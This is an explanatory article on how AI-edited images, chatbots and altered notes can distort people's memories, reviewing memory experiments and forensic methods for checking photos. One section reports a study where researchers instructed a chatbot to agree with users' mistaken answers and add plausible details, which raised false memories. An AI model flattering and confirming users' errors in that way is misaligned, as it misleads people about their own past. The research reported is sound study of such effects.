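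A false answer can come from a false recollection or from a guess. Someone who saw a smiling bride in the second set might have pictured her and attributed the smile to the original, or they might have had no memory of the original and answered from the version they had just seen. Both mistakes could mislead you about a real event, but a reminder to look at the original would probably correct a guess more easily than a vivid image.

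Participants knew that the second set had been through some kind of filter, and the images were labelled as AI-enhanced. This general label did not prevent the errors. It may have reduced them, but the researchers can't tell because all four groups saw it. The label also didn't specify what had changed. A note saying that the bride wasn't smiling in the original might work better, but they didn't test one.

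Results varied with the subject of the edit. With edited videos, participants gave false answers to 45 percent of the questions about people, compared with 19 percent in the control group. For questions about backgrounds and other surroundings, the figures were 33 and 10 percent, a larger relative increase. These comparisons rest on only a few images of each kind, but they are a reason for caution about the background edits that most of Wu and colleagues' participants considered acceptable.

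Neither familiarity with AI filters nor distrust of media and institutions made a reliable difference to the number of false answers participants gave. Older participants gave slightly fewer, with roughly one fewer false answer for every additional 30 years of age.

### Chatbots that confirm a mistake

A conversation can alter a memory without any picture. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot.

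Some people answered these questions in an online form, and others answered a chatbot with a fixed script. The last group talked to a language-model chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with whatever people said. If someone accepted that there was a camera where the car stopped, the chatbot told them they were right, added that the camera had probably captured the car, and praised their attention to detail.

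The memory test measured how many of the five false details people had accepted. They took it again a week later.

| Group | False memories out of 5, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Agreeing chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

On the first day, people questioned by the agreeing chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as people who weren't questioned, and about 1.7 times as many as those questioned with the form. The paper's figure of 36.4 percent for the chatbot group means that people formed false memories of 1.82 out of five details on average, not that 36.4 percent of them formed a false memory.

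At first, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group. Within a week the ratio had fallen to 1.8, because the control group had made more mistakes while the chatbot's effect hadn't faded. The control group may have filled gaps as their memory of the video faded, or the first test may have suggested false details to them. The chatbot group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group.

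Because the researchers told the chatbot to agree, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary assistants have this effect. It does separate the effect of the misleading questions from the effect of the chatbot's responses. The false details came from the questions, which were the same in all three questioned groups. The agreeing chatbot added only approval and a few plausible elaborations, but this still led to more false memories than the scripted version did.

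An assistant can give that approval when the mistake is yours. If you type, "Ana promised at the dinner to pay me back by March, didn't she?", and the assistant agrees and adds that this must have been a relief, it has confirmed your memory and added a detail without knowing anything about the dinner. Asking "What do my notes say about Ana and the loan?" is safer because it doesn't tell the assistant what answer you expect.

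Participants also saw the chatbot as having the authority of the police, since the researchers had introduced it as an AI police chatbot. But a machine may not need that authority to influence memory. Chan and colleagues mention a study in which a social robot gave people false information before a word-recognition test. Participants took up 77 percent of the false words, and the robot influenced them about as much as a human did.

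### How many people form false memories?

Brewin and Andrews think false memories are harder to create than reports of these experiments often suggest. They reviewed studies in which researchers tried to implant a memory of a childhood event, usually with false testimony from relatives or a doctored photo. On average, 47 percent of participants had some experience of remembering the event, but only 15 percent had what was probably a full memory. In the balloon study, the figures were 50 and 20 percent.

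Other researchers use different criteria for what counts as a false memory. One team, cited by Chan and colleagues, classified all the reports from eight studies with 423 participants by a single system. It counted 30.4 percent as false memories and another 23 percent as accepting the event to some degree. Much of the disagreement over rates is about how to classify people who say something like "I sort of think I remember being up in it".

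The dispute is sharpest over the best-known study of implanted memories. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell told 24 people a false story about getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, and a quarter of them came to remember it at least partly. In 2023 a team in Ireland repeated the study with 123 people and published the transcripts. Drouin and colleagues review the result and the argument that followed.

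Trained coders judged that 35 percent of the new participants had a false memory, but most of these were partial and only 8 percent were full. When the participants judged for themselves, just 14 percent said they remembered getting lost. Another 52 percent believed it had happened although they couldn't remember it.

Andrews and Brewin then reread the transcripts of the 43 people with supposed false memories. They looked for six core details of the planted story, such as crying, getting help from an elderly woman and rejoining the family. On average, these people mentioned only about one and a half of the six, even counting uncertain or altered versions. About half described another occasion when they might really have been lost. Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate of false memories could be as low as 4 percent.

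The replication's lead researchers replied that a count of details is a poor measure of remembering. One of the six details was the child's age. None of the people with full false memories mentioned it, yet it counted as much as being lost at all. Loftus and several colleagues added that people build false memories partly out of real experiences, so traces of a real event don't make the memory true. They also pointed out that studies have produced memories of highly implausible events.

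Parents don't know about every time a child wandered off in a shop, so some "false" memories of getting lost are probably true. This is a smaller problem for the balloon ride, which relatives would be more likely to know about, and it hardly affects the doctored-video experiments. Nash and Wade's recordings of the whole quiz confirmed that none of the students had wrongly taken money.

The critics' distinction between remembering and believing matters less if you want to know what happened to you. Someone who wrongly believes they got lost as a child has a false account of their childhood, even if they don't remember the event. Counting beliefs as well as memories raises the effect in the Irish study above the headline figure, to about two-thirds of participants, although some of them may really have got lost.

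Results also depend heavily on method. In one experiment, interviewers used social pressure and guided imagery to persuade students that they had committed a crime as teenagers, and the original analysis found false memories in 70 percent of them. When other researchers separated memories from beliefs and speculation, the figure fell to between 26 and 30 percent. Defenders of the implantation research argue that such experiments may instead understate the effect, because two short interviews are mild compared with months of discussion among friends, relatives or therapists. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't last long enough to test it.

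### Is video worse than text?

Murphy and colleagues tested whether fake video distorts memory more than text alone, using film remakes that don't exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Each of their 436 participants read about four real remakes and two invented ones, and also watched clips for half of the six films. The clips of invented remakes were deepfakes, videos in which AI puts one person's face on another.

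On average, 49 percent of participants falsely remembered the invented films, and deepfake clips made no reliable difference compared with text alone. For the Will Smith film, the rate was 39 percent with a deepfake and 45 percent with text alone. For an invented *Captain Marvel* with Charlize Theron, it was 75 percent with a deepfake and 70 percent without.

The study used a loose definition of remembering, which included having only heard of the film. Everyone also read a description, so the comparison shows what a deepfake adds to text, not what it does on its own. And a film you might have heard of is very different from a dinner you attended. But an earlier study that Murphy and colleagues cite, which used invented news stories, also found that deepfakes didn't reliably produce more false memories than text or text with a photo.

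For childhood events, false text has even prompted more reports of memories than doctored photos. Brewin and Andrews report that in an experiment with the balloon ride, 82 percent of people who read a false description reported images or memories of the ride, compared with 50 percent of those who saw a doctored photo. This may be because readers have to imagine the scene, which gives them more material that they can later mistake for memory. A photo leaves less to imagine and also contains details that a person can recognise as wrong.

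These findings don't contradict those of Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who compared altered visuals with unaltered ones and had no text condition. They also show that your memory can be distorted even if nobody fakes a video. A wrong sentence in a summary of the dinner could affect your memory as much as a doctored clip, and it is much easier to produce by accident.

People who saw convincing footage could still question it. When Murphy and colleagues told participants that some of the films might be fake and asked them to reconsider, the participants rated the real films at 66 out of 100 for truthfulness and the invented ones at 30. A specific reason for doubt may help more than a general label, although people may find it easier to reconsider a film title than a memory of their own family.

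### Altered records of your own life

Most of the experiments that used people's own pasts are older. The balloon and Viking-ship studies had 20 participants each, Nash and Wade's experiments had 30 each, and Clark and colleagues had 20. In all of them, the researchers made the fakes and presented them as genuine. The experiments show that a doctored record can lead some people to believe they did things they never did, and sometimes to remember doing them. The samples are too small to estimate how often this would happen outside a laboratory.

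The studies of generative AI are larger, but they tested memory for strangers' pictures, a filmed robbery and cinema releases. It isn't clear whether the effects would be stronger or weaker for a personal photo library. You know much more about a dinner you attended than about a picture you saw for five seconds, which gives you more to check a false detail against. But people become easier to mislead as a memory fades, and an app may show you the same edited picture for years.

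It is also unclear how making the edit yourself affects your memory. You know at first that the picture is false, which ought to help. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people may eventually forget their own edits and then react like anyone else who sees an altered photo. Their experiment didn't test this, because the researchers made all the edits.

Most of the personal experiments also added something to the past, such as a balloon ride or a theft, but in the dinner photo somebody may have taken Ana out. Pataranutaporn and colleagues included some removals but didn't report results for these separately. The closest evidence about people's own actions is the experiment in which Mazzoni, Clark and Nash cast doubt on genuine clips. If an edited photo works similarly, you could still picture Ana at the table but would be less willing to say that she was there.

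## Whether people notice changed records, and how they check a memory

An altered record does the most harm when its owner doesn't notice the change. Experiments suggest that most people don't notice tampering even in a list they typed a minute earlier.

### A word added to your own list

Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, tested whether students at the University of Waterloo in Canada would notice a changed record. Each student heard about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed them into a file. The researcher then switched off the screen while the student counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the screen came back on, the student wrote the words on paper with the file open, and rated from 0 to 100 percent how confident they were that each word had been in the original list. The first three rounds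 were normal, but during the fourth the researcher secretly added a word to the file.

All 72 students in the first experiment copied out the extra word, but 19 of them then gave it a confidence rating of zero, so copying it doesn't prove they believed in it. They may have thought their job was to reproduce whatever was in the file.

Students who found the added word in the middle of their list were on average 79 percent confident in it, close to their 89 percent for genuine words. Students who found it at the start were only 46 percent confident. When the researchers asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, 86 percent of those with the word in the middle and 56 percent of those with it at the start showed no sign of having noticed the addition.

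The researchers then said they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. Only 28 percent identified it when it was in the middle, and 53 percent when it was at the start. Guessing would have been right about 5 percent of the time. Everyone who got it wrong picked a word they had heard, so people who know that a record contains an error can end up rejecting an accurate part of it.

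Two further experiments, one with 40 students and one with 120, tested what students remembered once the file was gone. In a surprise test, they had to say whether each word had been in the final list they heard. The table gives the percentage of words they said were in that list.

| Type of word | File open (120 students) | From memory (40 students) | From memory (120 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
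| Genuine words from the final list | 98 | 66 | 70 |
| The added word | 77–78 | 60 | 45–50 |
| Words from the previous list | not tested | 40 | 35 |
| New words | not tested | 2.5 | 4 |

In the smaller experiment, students accepted the added word about as often as the genuine ones. In the larger one, they could tell the added word from the genuine ones to some extent, but still accepted it more than ten times as often as a new word.

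They recognized the added word because they had seen it in the file, but they were wrong about where it came from. They made the same error, a failure of source monitoring, with more than a third of the words from the previous list.

In the larger experiment, 54 percent of students who had accepted the false entry with the file open accepted it again from memory, compared with 26 percent of those who had rejected it. Noticing a false entry may protect your memory, but the students who noticed may have remembered the list better to begin with.

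Suppose you typed the names of everyone at the dinner into a notes app, and a relative with access to it added Ana. Risko and colleagues think their results underestimate the risk in cases like this, because the students reopened the file after less than a minute, whereas you might open yours after two years. But the students' words were unrelated, so they had no context to help them spot a false one. You know who was speaking to whom that year and who needed a lift home, and some of that might contradict a false name. The students also lost nothing by copying out a wrong word, so they may have had less reason to check than you would.

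The researchers added words but never removed any. A missing word may be harder to notice than an extra one, because nothing unfamiliar is there to make you hesitate. In the larger experiment, even students who accepted an added word in the middle of the list hesitated over it, taking about 1.6 seconds compared with 1.1 seconds for a genuine word in that position.

### What a warning changes

People have several reasons to trust a file over their own sense that something is wrong. They tend to remember less when they expect to have a record. When they don't recognise an entry, they can assume they forgot it because they wrote it down so they wouldn't have to remember it. Computer files are also usually reliable, so trusting them is normally sensible.

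Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, tried to weaken that trust. They repeated the experiment with 32 students, but after the fourth round they revealed which word they had added to the file. They then added another word in a fifth round. The share of students who accepted the added word fell from 94 to 72 percent. Two-thirds of the students suspected an addition in the fifth round, but only about a third could identify it.

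These students had to judge every word in turn, and nearly all the words were genuine, so some may have got into the habit of saying yes. In a second experiment, 160 people online avoided this problem by typing out only the words they believed they had originally seen. Half of them received the warning after the fourth round.

| Group | Added word, fourth round | Added word, fifth round | Genuine word, fourth round | Genuine word, fifth round |
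|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 78% | 41% | 93% | 90% |
| Not warned | 65% | 58% | 94% | 88% |

The warning cut acceptance of the false word almost in half but hardly changed acceptance of the genuine word used for comparison. People became more selective instead of doubting everything in the file. Still, four in ten accepted a false word in a file they knew someone had altered in the previous round.

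In the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, a general label saying that AI had enhanced the pictures did not prevent false answers. The warning about the word list was much more specific, telling people that someone had changed that file and giving an example. That may be why it worked better, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

In a third experiment, the researchers told half of the participants before the final list that they would not have the file during the test. These participants still typed the words, but they were less likely to accept an added word when they saw the file after all, probably because they had tried harder to remember the list. If a conversation matters to you, it may help to try to remember it even though your phone is recording, so that you can compare the recording with your own memory.

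### Your own statements, handed back

A record of your own words seems especially trustworthy. Earlier research found that misinformation influences people more when it comes from a credible source, such as a memory psychologist, than when it comes from a four-year-old boy. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) reasoned in *Self-delivered misinformation* that people consider few sources more credible than themselves.

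Studies of whether people notice changed records built on a card trick. A researcher held up two photos of faces, asked participants which was more attractive, then secretly handed them the one they had not chosen. Participants failed to notice and even explained why they had preferred the face they had been handed. Psychologists call this choice blindness. They call it memory blindness when the swap concerns what a witness remembers and changes that memory.

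Stille and her colleagues showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping. Participants then marked how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as that the older man wore glasses. They marked their answers on removable stickers, so an experimenter could peel one off and mark a different answer on the scale underneath. The experimenters changed three answers per person, on average by more than half the length of the scale. They then went through the answers with each participant and asked for reasons. Someone who had denied that a kidnapper wore glasses might be asked why they had said he did.

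Only minutes after answering questions about a film, most participants missed changes to their answers and defended answers they had never given. Most of these people later changed their account of the film to match the altered answers, whereas only a small minority did so when the experimenters had not altered the answer. Not every change made their memory worse, because the experimenters moved wrong answers towards the correct one.

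Other experiments, which Stille and colleagues review, had very different results:

- Cochran and colleagues, who introduced the term memory blindness, showed people slides of a crime online and later misreported which suspect they had picked from a photo line-up. Of those who missed the switch, 54 percent changed their pick when asked again, and 57 percent of these changes matched the switch. That is about three in ten of the people who missed it.
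- Sagana and colleagues had people speak briefly to two pretend tourists and then pick them out from photos. People missed 41 percent of the switches. When the same team used filmed crimes, people missed 6 percent or none at all. A day later only two of 37 people chose differently from before, and neither choice matched the switch.
- In another study, people answered questions about rules they had broken during their lives. They missed only about 10 percent of the changes to their answers.

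The last result is the closest to personal history, and it is reassuring. People usually know whether they have done something serious, and they notice when a record of their own answers is wrong. They are much worse with passing details of a film. A dinner includes both kinds of fact. You would probably notice if your notes said you had borrowed money from Ana when you had lent it, but you might not notice if they said "by May" instead of "by March".

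A better memory doesn't guarantee that you will catch a change. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* discusses a field study of eyewitnesses who had picked people out of a line-up. Witnesses who had picked correctly were more likely to say at the end that they had noticed their choice had been switched. But those who objected straight away had been no more accurate in the line-up than those who missed the switch. Attention, or a willingness to contradict the experimenter, may also matter.

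Software now often rewrites people's own statements without intent to deceive. You might dictate a note after the dinner, and an assistant might tidy "she said she'd try to pay me back" into "she said she'd pay me back". When you read it later, you will take it for your own account. The experiments suggest you may miss the difference and even find reasons why the new wording is right. Keeping the original dictation lets you compare the two.

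### Noticing a changed photo

You can catch an altered photo by noticing that it differs from the picture you remember, or by spotting traces of the edit, such as a shadow with nothing to cast it.

People often fail to notice changes to a scene, which psychologists call change blindness. Risko and colleagues point out that participants in such experiments are typically looking for a change, whereas their own students had no reason to look for one. Someone scrolling through a photo library is more like the students. In the experiments with swapped faces and line-up photos, people also accepted a picture of a different person as the one they had chosen.

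Familiarity and attention probably help people notice changes. The people in Wu and colleagues' study who noticed unwanted losses, such as the missing pier, had chosen the photos because they were meaningful and had just asked for an edit, so they were looking closely. People would look much less closely at an edit that someone else made to one of several thousand holiday pictures.

Looking for traces of an edit has a different weakness. A photo nobody altered can contain strange details, like Tessa Coates's mismatched poses, and a fake can be convincing, as the Cottingley fairies were. The fairy pictures fooled a photographer who examined them, but Elsie's father, who knew the girls, asked about the bits of paper. You have a similar advantage with your own photos. You may not be able to tell whether software filled in a patch of wall, but you may know that your grandmother's dining room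 has a window there.

### How people choose a check

Once you doubt a memory, you have to decide how to check it. The American news anchor Brian Williams repeatedly said he was in a helicopter that came under fire in Iraq in 2003, but others proved this false. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2017), in *A robust preference for cheap-and-easy strategies over reliable strategies*, ask why people like Williams don't find the evidence against their memories themselves when others find it so readily.

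In the first experiment, 100 students each described a childhood memory and a recent one. They imagined someone telling them that the event had never happened, and listed five ways to check for themselves whether it had. One student, who remembered being unhappy about wearing a dress to her parents' wedding, suggested watching the home videos. Another, who remembered riding a jet-ski for the first time, suggested going jet-skiing again to bring back more details.

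Of the 1,000 suggestions, 46 percent involved asking other people, 20 percent involved physical evidence such as letters or scars, and only 12 percent involved photos or videos. The rest were mostly attempts to remember more or to judge whether the event was plausible.

Students also rated how reliable each check was, how likely they were to use it, and how much it would cost them in money, time, effort or aggravation. They said they were less likely to use costly checks and more likely to use reliable ones, but cost predicted their answers about twice as strongly as reliability did (standardised coefficients of -0.53 and 0.26). The researchers call this the cheap-strategy bias.

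In the students' ratings, the effort a check took was almost unrelated to its reliability, so a bias toward easy checks doesn't mean that people deliberately choose bad ones. The bias causes trouble when the easier check is less reliable, for example when you could ask your brother in the next room but the recording of the dinner is on an old phone in the attic.

A second experiment tested whether the bias came from asking about events that didn't matter much. In it, 104 students each described an important recent memory, such as a car crash, and a trivial one, such as a hangover on the last day of a holiday. The bias was almost exactly the same size for both.

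A third experiment varied the stakes. The researchers asked 183 people to imagine that they and a friend had seen someone get seriously hurt at a party or festival, and that the friend later disputed their memory. Some imagined preparing a statement for the police, and the others a story for a family dinner. People in the police group thought accuracy was more important and said they were somewhat more likely to use the checks they had listed. But they gave cost and reliability much the same relative weight as the family group did, so higher stakes may lead people to check more without choosing more reliable checks.

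These findings concern what people said they would do. Someone facing a real police interview might search the attic after all. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest adapting methods from studies of the sources people actually use when they try to back up an alibi.

A later study asked people to rate five general types of check. Zhang, Nash and Otgaar (2023), in *Preference for cheap-and-easy memory verification strategies*, gave 535 British adults the scenario with the family dinner. Their average ratings on seven-point scales were as follows:

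| Type of check | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Considering whether the memory is plausible | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Mentally reconstructing the scene | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Asking other people | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Looking for photos, videos, notes or other physical evidence | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Going back to the place | 4.8 | 3.8 |

People considered physical evidence by far the most reliable, and thought getting it took only moderate effort. Yet when they came up with their own checks, only about 16 percent involved photos, videos or messages, while 55 percent involved asking somebody.

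These opinions about reliability may be wrong. Mentally reconstructing the scene came second, but it can resemble imagining an event, which makes people more confident that the event happened, whether or not it did. Psychologists call this effect imagination inflation. In *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, Dudek and Polczyk (2025) asked 279 people in Poland to rate how sure they were that various events had happened to them before the age of ten. A week later, participants imagined three of the events, and after another week they rated them all again. On an eight-point scale, their confidence rose by 0.74 points for the imagined events and by 0.18 for comparable events they hadn't imagined.

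Going back over something you experienced can bring up real details. But if you aren't sure whether Ana was at a dinner and you picture her at the table, you can't tell whether you are remembering her or imagining her. Picturing the scene several times may make you more certain, but it doesn't give you any more evidence that she was there.

### People who distrust their memory

Nash and colleagues suspected that people choose easy checks because they trust their memory too much to bother with harder ones. Consistent with this, the bias toward easy checks was larger for recent memories, which people tend to trust more, than for childhood memories. If the explanation is right, people who distrust their memory should show less of this bias.

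Memory distrust is a lack of confidence in your own memory, and it can be a lasting trait or a passing state. Zhang and colleagues measured the trait with two questionnaires, one about forgetting things that happened and the other about remembering things that didn't. The two kinds of distrust overlap only partly. For example, you might worry that you forget people's promises without suspecting that you remember promises they never made.

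The researchers found the opposite of what they expected. The table compares how strongly cost and reliability influenced the choice of checks among the quarter of participants who worried most about false memories and the quarter who worried least.

| Participants | Influence of cost | Influence of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted their memory most | -0.35 | 0.27 |
| Distrusted their memory most | -0.53 | 0.14 |

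Cost had only slightly more influence than reliability among people who trusted their memory, but almost four times as much among those who distrusted it. Across the whole sample, however, memory distrust had only a small effect on the bias. The effect of worries about forgetting was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the types of check people had suggested.

The researchers tentatively suggest that people who distrust their memory are cynical about checking the past. Those who worried about forgetting also said they were less likely to check at all. If the researchers are right, the people with the most doubts are also the quickest to settle them with whatever evidence is at hand. But the study measured distrust without changing it, so something else could explain both the distrust and the choice of checks.

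Two experiments in 2025 tried to make people distrust their memories. In *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025) showed 622 people 40 pictures and tested them the next day on half of these, mixed with new ones. The researchers then told one group that they tended to recognise pictures they had never seen, and another that they tended to miss pictures they had seen, regardless of how the participants had actually scored. A third group received no feedback. Everyone then took a second test with the remaining pictures.

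The feedback changed how much evidence people wanted before they said they had seen a picture. The researchers measured this with the criterion, which is zero when people lean neither way and positive when they lean towards answering "new". It averaged 0.16 without feedback, 0.40 among people who thought they had false memories, and -0.15 among those who thought they forgot things. A randomly chosen person from the false-memory group would be stricter than one from the forgetting group 76 percent of the time.

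But the feedback changed how much people said they distrusted their memory by only about half a point on a ten-point scale. They may have adjusted their strategy just to win the $3 bonus for top scorers, or the two questions about distrust may have been too general to detect a change.

Whatever the mechanism, the result matters for family arguments. If Ana keeps telling you that you remember things that never happened, you may stop mentioning true memories as well as false ones. You may become too ready to agree that something happened if she keeps saying you forget everything. Either could happen even if you don't feel that your memory has got worse.

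Dudek and Polczyk lowered people's trust in their own memory. Participants had to recall eight childhood events, which is hard enough to make many people doubt themselves. They then had two minutes to memorise 60 words, after which a computer displayed false feedback that they had done badly compared with others. It also displayed vague statements about memory lapses that apply to almost everyone. Participants' average trust in their memory fell from 71 to 53, while a control group's hardly changed.

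This did not make them more prone to imagination inflation, and neither did a lasting distrust of their memory. One possible reason is that the imagined events came from their own minds, so they had no outside source to defer to. Distrust may matter more when somebody else offers an answer. One study found that people who distrusted their memory accepted more misinformation about an event they had witnessed, but another attempt to find the same effect failed.

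### An AI assistant as the cheapest check

None of these studies offered people an AI assistant, so applying their findings to one is an inference. Asking an assistant takes a few seconds and costs little or nothing. It also spares you the awkwardness of asking Ana whether she is going back on her word. That awkwardness counts as a cost too, because the researchers' definition of cost included aggravation.

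The students' ratings, with coefficients of -0.53 for effort and 0.26 for reliability, suggest that a check one standard deviation easier than another can be roughly two standard deviations less reliable and still be about equally attractive. If the same pattern holds for asking an AI assistant, which the students never considered, and if people act as they say they would, many will turn to an assistant first, even for important memories and even if they know that it makes mistakes.

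Whether using an assistant makes you more accurate depends partly on what you would have done otherwise. A quick search of your records is probably better than not checking at all. But if you use the assistant instead of asking your brother, who was there, you may lose the only source who remembers the event independently, because the assistant has only the records and what you have told it. Your brother could also be wrong, and how much to trust each source is a separate question.

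An assistant could also help people check their memories better. People already consider physical evidence the most reliable, but the effort of finding it probably puts many of them off. An assistant that finds every photo from the evening, or opens the recording at the point where the loan came up, makes the most reliable check almost as easy as the least reliable. It is better to ask it to play that part of the recording than to ask what Ana promised, because you would still have to check its answer.

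It also helps to write down what you remember before you ask the assistant. The students in the word-list experiments had only the altered file to look at, and many could no longer separate what they had heard from what they had read. A note kept somewhere the assistant can't edit preserves your account from before you saw the record. The note may still be wrong, but if it differs from the record, you will know there is something to look into.

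## What forensic examination can and cannot show about a file

Suppose you wrote in a note that Ana was at the table, but she isn't in the dinner photo. Examining the file can sometimes show which phone took the photo, whether the file has changed, and how someone altered it. The most useful method is finding another copy, which takes no expertise.

### Comparing copies

The best copy is one that left your photo library before the suspected edit. It might be in a computer backup, on an old phone or in a message you sent at the time.

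Professionals look for originals too. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected images, videos and recordings that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. To decide which were fake, they tried to trace each one to its source, for example with a reverse image search, and looked for signs of AI in the file itself. When they rechecked a tenth of their labels, they disagreed about whether the item was real or fake for none of the images and 2.1 percent of the videos. They disagreed more often about whether they could tell.

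A case in Yu, Zhang and colleagues' *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) shows how much an original can help. According to the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, somebody submitted an edited photo as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. The edit removed two parked vehicles. The researchers gave both photos to 24 detection systems, and none classified both correctly. A person comparing the photos could see without any software that the vehicles were missing from one.

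If two copies have the same hash, they are identical. So if an old phone has been switched off since the week of the dinner and its copy matches the one in your library, nobody has edited the photo since that week. Different hashes don't prove that someone edited the photo, because a messaging app that shrinks a picture also changes its hash. You can then view both copies at the same size and switch between them, checking the edges and the background for differences.

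Comparing a photo's dimensions with those of other pictures from the same camera can reveal cropping. A cropped photo contains no invented pixels for a detector to find, but it is usually smaller than the others or a different shape.

You can't tell from a difference between two copies which came first. If your brother's copy includes Ana and yours doesn't, he may have added her. The date of your message to him helps, because the photo is less likely to have been edited before you sent it that night than in the two years since.

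### Reading the metadata

Most phone photos contain a lot of metadata unless an app has stripped it out. For *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) gathered about a million web images whose metadata named a smartphone maker. About 98 percent also included the time of capture, and a similar share included the exposure settings, but only 47 percent included location data.

You can compare these values with other records of the evening, such as a card payment, a taxi receipt or your messages. The exposure settings also give a rough measure of how bright the scene was:

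exposure value = log₂(f-number² / exposure time in seconds) − log₂(ISO / 100)

A photo taken at f/1.8, 1/30 of a second and ISO 800 has an exposure value of about 3.6, which fits a dim restaurant. A sunny street would be around 15. If a relative says the photo was taken at lunch on a sunny terrace, the settings are evidence against that.

Another field lists the software that last wrote the file. Researchers who need unedited photos often discard any file where this field lists an editing program. In your own library, an editing program's name in this field shows that the photo went through that program, but somebody may only have straightened it.

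Metadata is easy to copy or forge unless the camera signed it. Von Stryk and Keuper's filters removed almost a tenth of their images as probable logos, maps, screenshots and other non-photographs, even though each image's metadata named a phone. Eighteen of the remaining pictures had coordinates in Antarctica. Metadata that fits everything else you know is therefore mild support for a photo, while a contradiction is more informative because it gives you something specific to explain.

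### The photo app's own records

The edit history in the app is the next place to look, although it won't help with an edit saved as a copy.

The phone also keeps a database that its owner doesn't normally see. When someone takes or saves a photo on an iPhone, the system records details in a file called Photos.sqlite, as Packt's *Analyzing photos and videos* explains. *How Did That Photo Get on That iPhone?*, a guide from the forensic software company MSAB, recommends checking this database when a picture sits among the phone's own photos but has missing or conflicting metadata. Suppose a relative removed Ana from the photo and sent it back to you, and you saved it. The edited version might look like one of your own photos, but the database could help an examiner work out that it came from elsewhere.

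The database may contain traces of photos that no longer exist, but reading it usually takes special software or a specialist. Linux Sleuthing (2013), an examiner's blog, explained that encryption made deleted files on iPhones almost impossible to recover, but that deleted database entries sometimes survived because the software didn't always overwrite them. That was many versions of iOS ago, so an examiner would have to check whether such entries can still be recovered from your phone. It makes sense to avoid deleting things from a phone you may want examined.

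### Sensor noise as a camera fingerprint

Tiny manufacturing flaws make each pixel on a camera's sensor respond slightly too strongly or too weakly to light. The pattern stays the same from photo to photo and differs between sensors, even in phones of the same model. Examiners call it photo response non-uniformity, or PRNU, and use it as a fingerprint.

To test whether a particular phone took a photo, an examiner goes through these steps:

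1. Collect about 20 or more photos that the phone definitely took. Smooth each one with a noise filter and subtract the smooth version from the photo, which leaves mostly noise.
2. Combine the noise from all these photos. Random noise largely cancels out, and the sensor's fixed pattern remains.
3. Extract the noise from the disputed photo in the same way and measure how well it correlates with the pattern.
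4. Shift one against the other by every possible distance and measure the correlation each time.

The score compares the correlation in the correct position with the typical correlation elsewhere:

score = (correlation when aligned)² / (average of the squared correlations at other shifts)

If the phone took the photo, the correlation should peak sharply when the two line up. Examiners have commonly treated a score above 60 as a match. They can also run the test on parts of a picture. If the fingerprint is present everywhere except in a patch of wall beside your grandmother, somebody may have replaced that patch.

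Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020) report in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* that false matches occurred less than once in a thousand comparisons on older devices. They then tested more than 33,000 Flickr pictures from newer phones and cameras, comparing them with the fingerprints of other people's devices of the same model. The false-match rate was below 1 percent for most iPhones but 8.5 percent for the iPhone 11 Pro, 18 percent for the Samsung Galaxy S10 and 29 percent for the Huawei P20 Pro, although the sample included only two P20 Pros.

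Most of the false matches on the iPhone 11 Pro involved Portrait mode, in which software processes the background. Such processing can leave the same pattern in photos from different phones. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) traces false matches on several Galaxy models to shared diagonal patterns, which don't appear in raw images. Iuliani and colleagues found that photos from the wrong device often scored well above the typical photo from the right one, so a stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem.

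Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested 30 recent phones. To keep false matches to 5 percent, they had to raise the threshold from 60 to between 213 and 2,652, depending on the model and software version. At those thresholds, the test recognised only 11 to 53 percent of the photos a phone had taken.

They improved on this by subtracting the photo's average score against other phones of the same model and software version. This removes much of the shared pattern and leaves what is particular to one phone. With the new score, they recognised 44 to 94 percent of true matches. The largest gain was on one version of the iPhone 17 Pro Max software, from 11 to 94 percent.

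The individual fingerprint survives in modern phone photos, but the new test isn't ready for real cases. Its 5 percent false-match rate is far too high for forensic work, each group contained only two to six phones, and it assumes the right phone is among the candidates. Even a perfect match would show only which phone took the dinner photo.

### Compression, light and geometry

When a phone saves a photo as a JPEG, it divides the picture into small blocks, converts each block into numbers that describe its patterns, and rounds those numbers. Saving the photo again with different settings rounds them a second time, which can leave gaps in the values. Suppose the first save rounds to multiples of 7 and the second to multiples of 3. The values 0, 7, 14 and 21 become 0, 6, 15 and 21, so 3, 9, 12 and 18 are missing. Real files are messier, but an examiner can look for the same kind of gaps.

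Repeated compression has many innocent causes, such as sending a photo through a messaging app. A part of the picture with a different compression history from the rest is more suspicious, because somebody may have pasted it in from another file.

Examiners also check whether the scene makes physical sense. Lines drawn from points on shadows through the matching points on the objects should meet at the light source, and the parallel edges of a table should converge towards one point in the distance. According to *EditSleuth* (2026), a dataset for training edit detectors, adding an object typically leaves broken edges or inconsistent light and shadows, and removing one tends to leave blurred or repeated textures.

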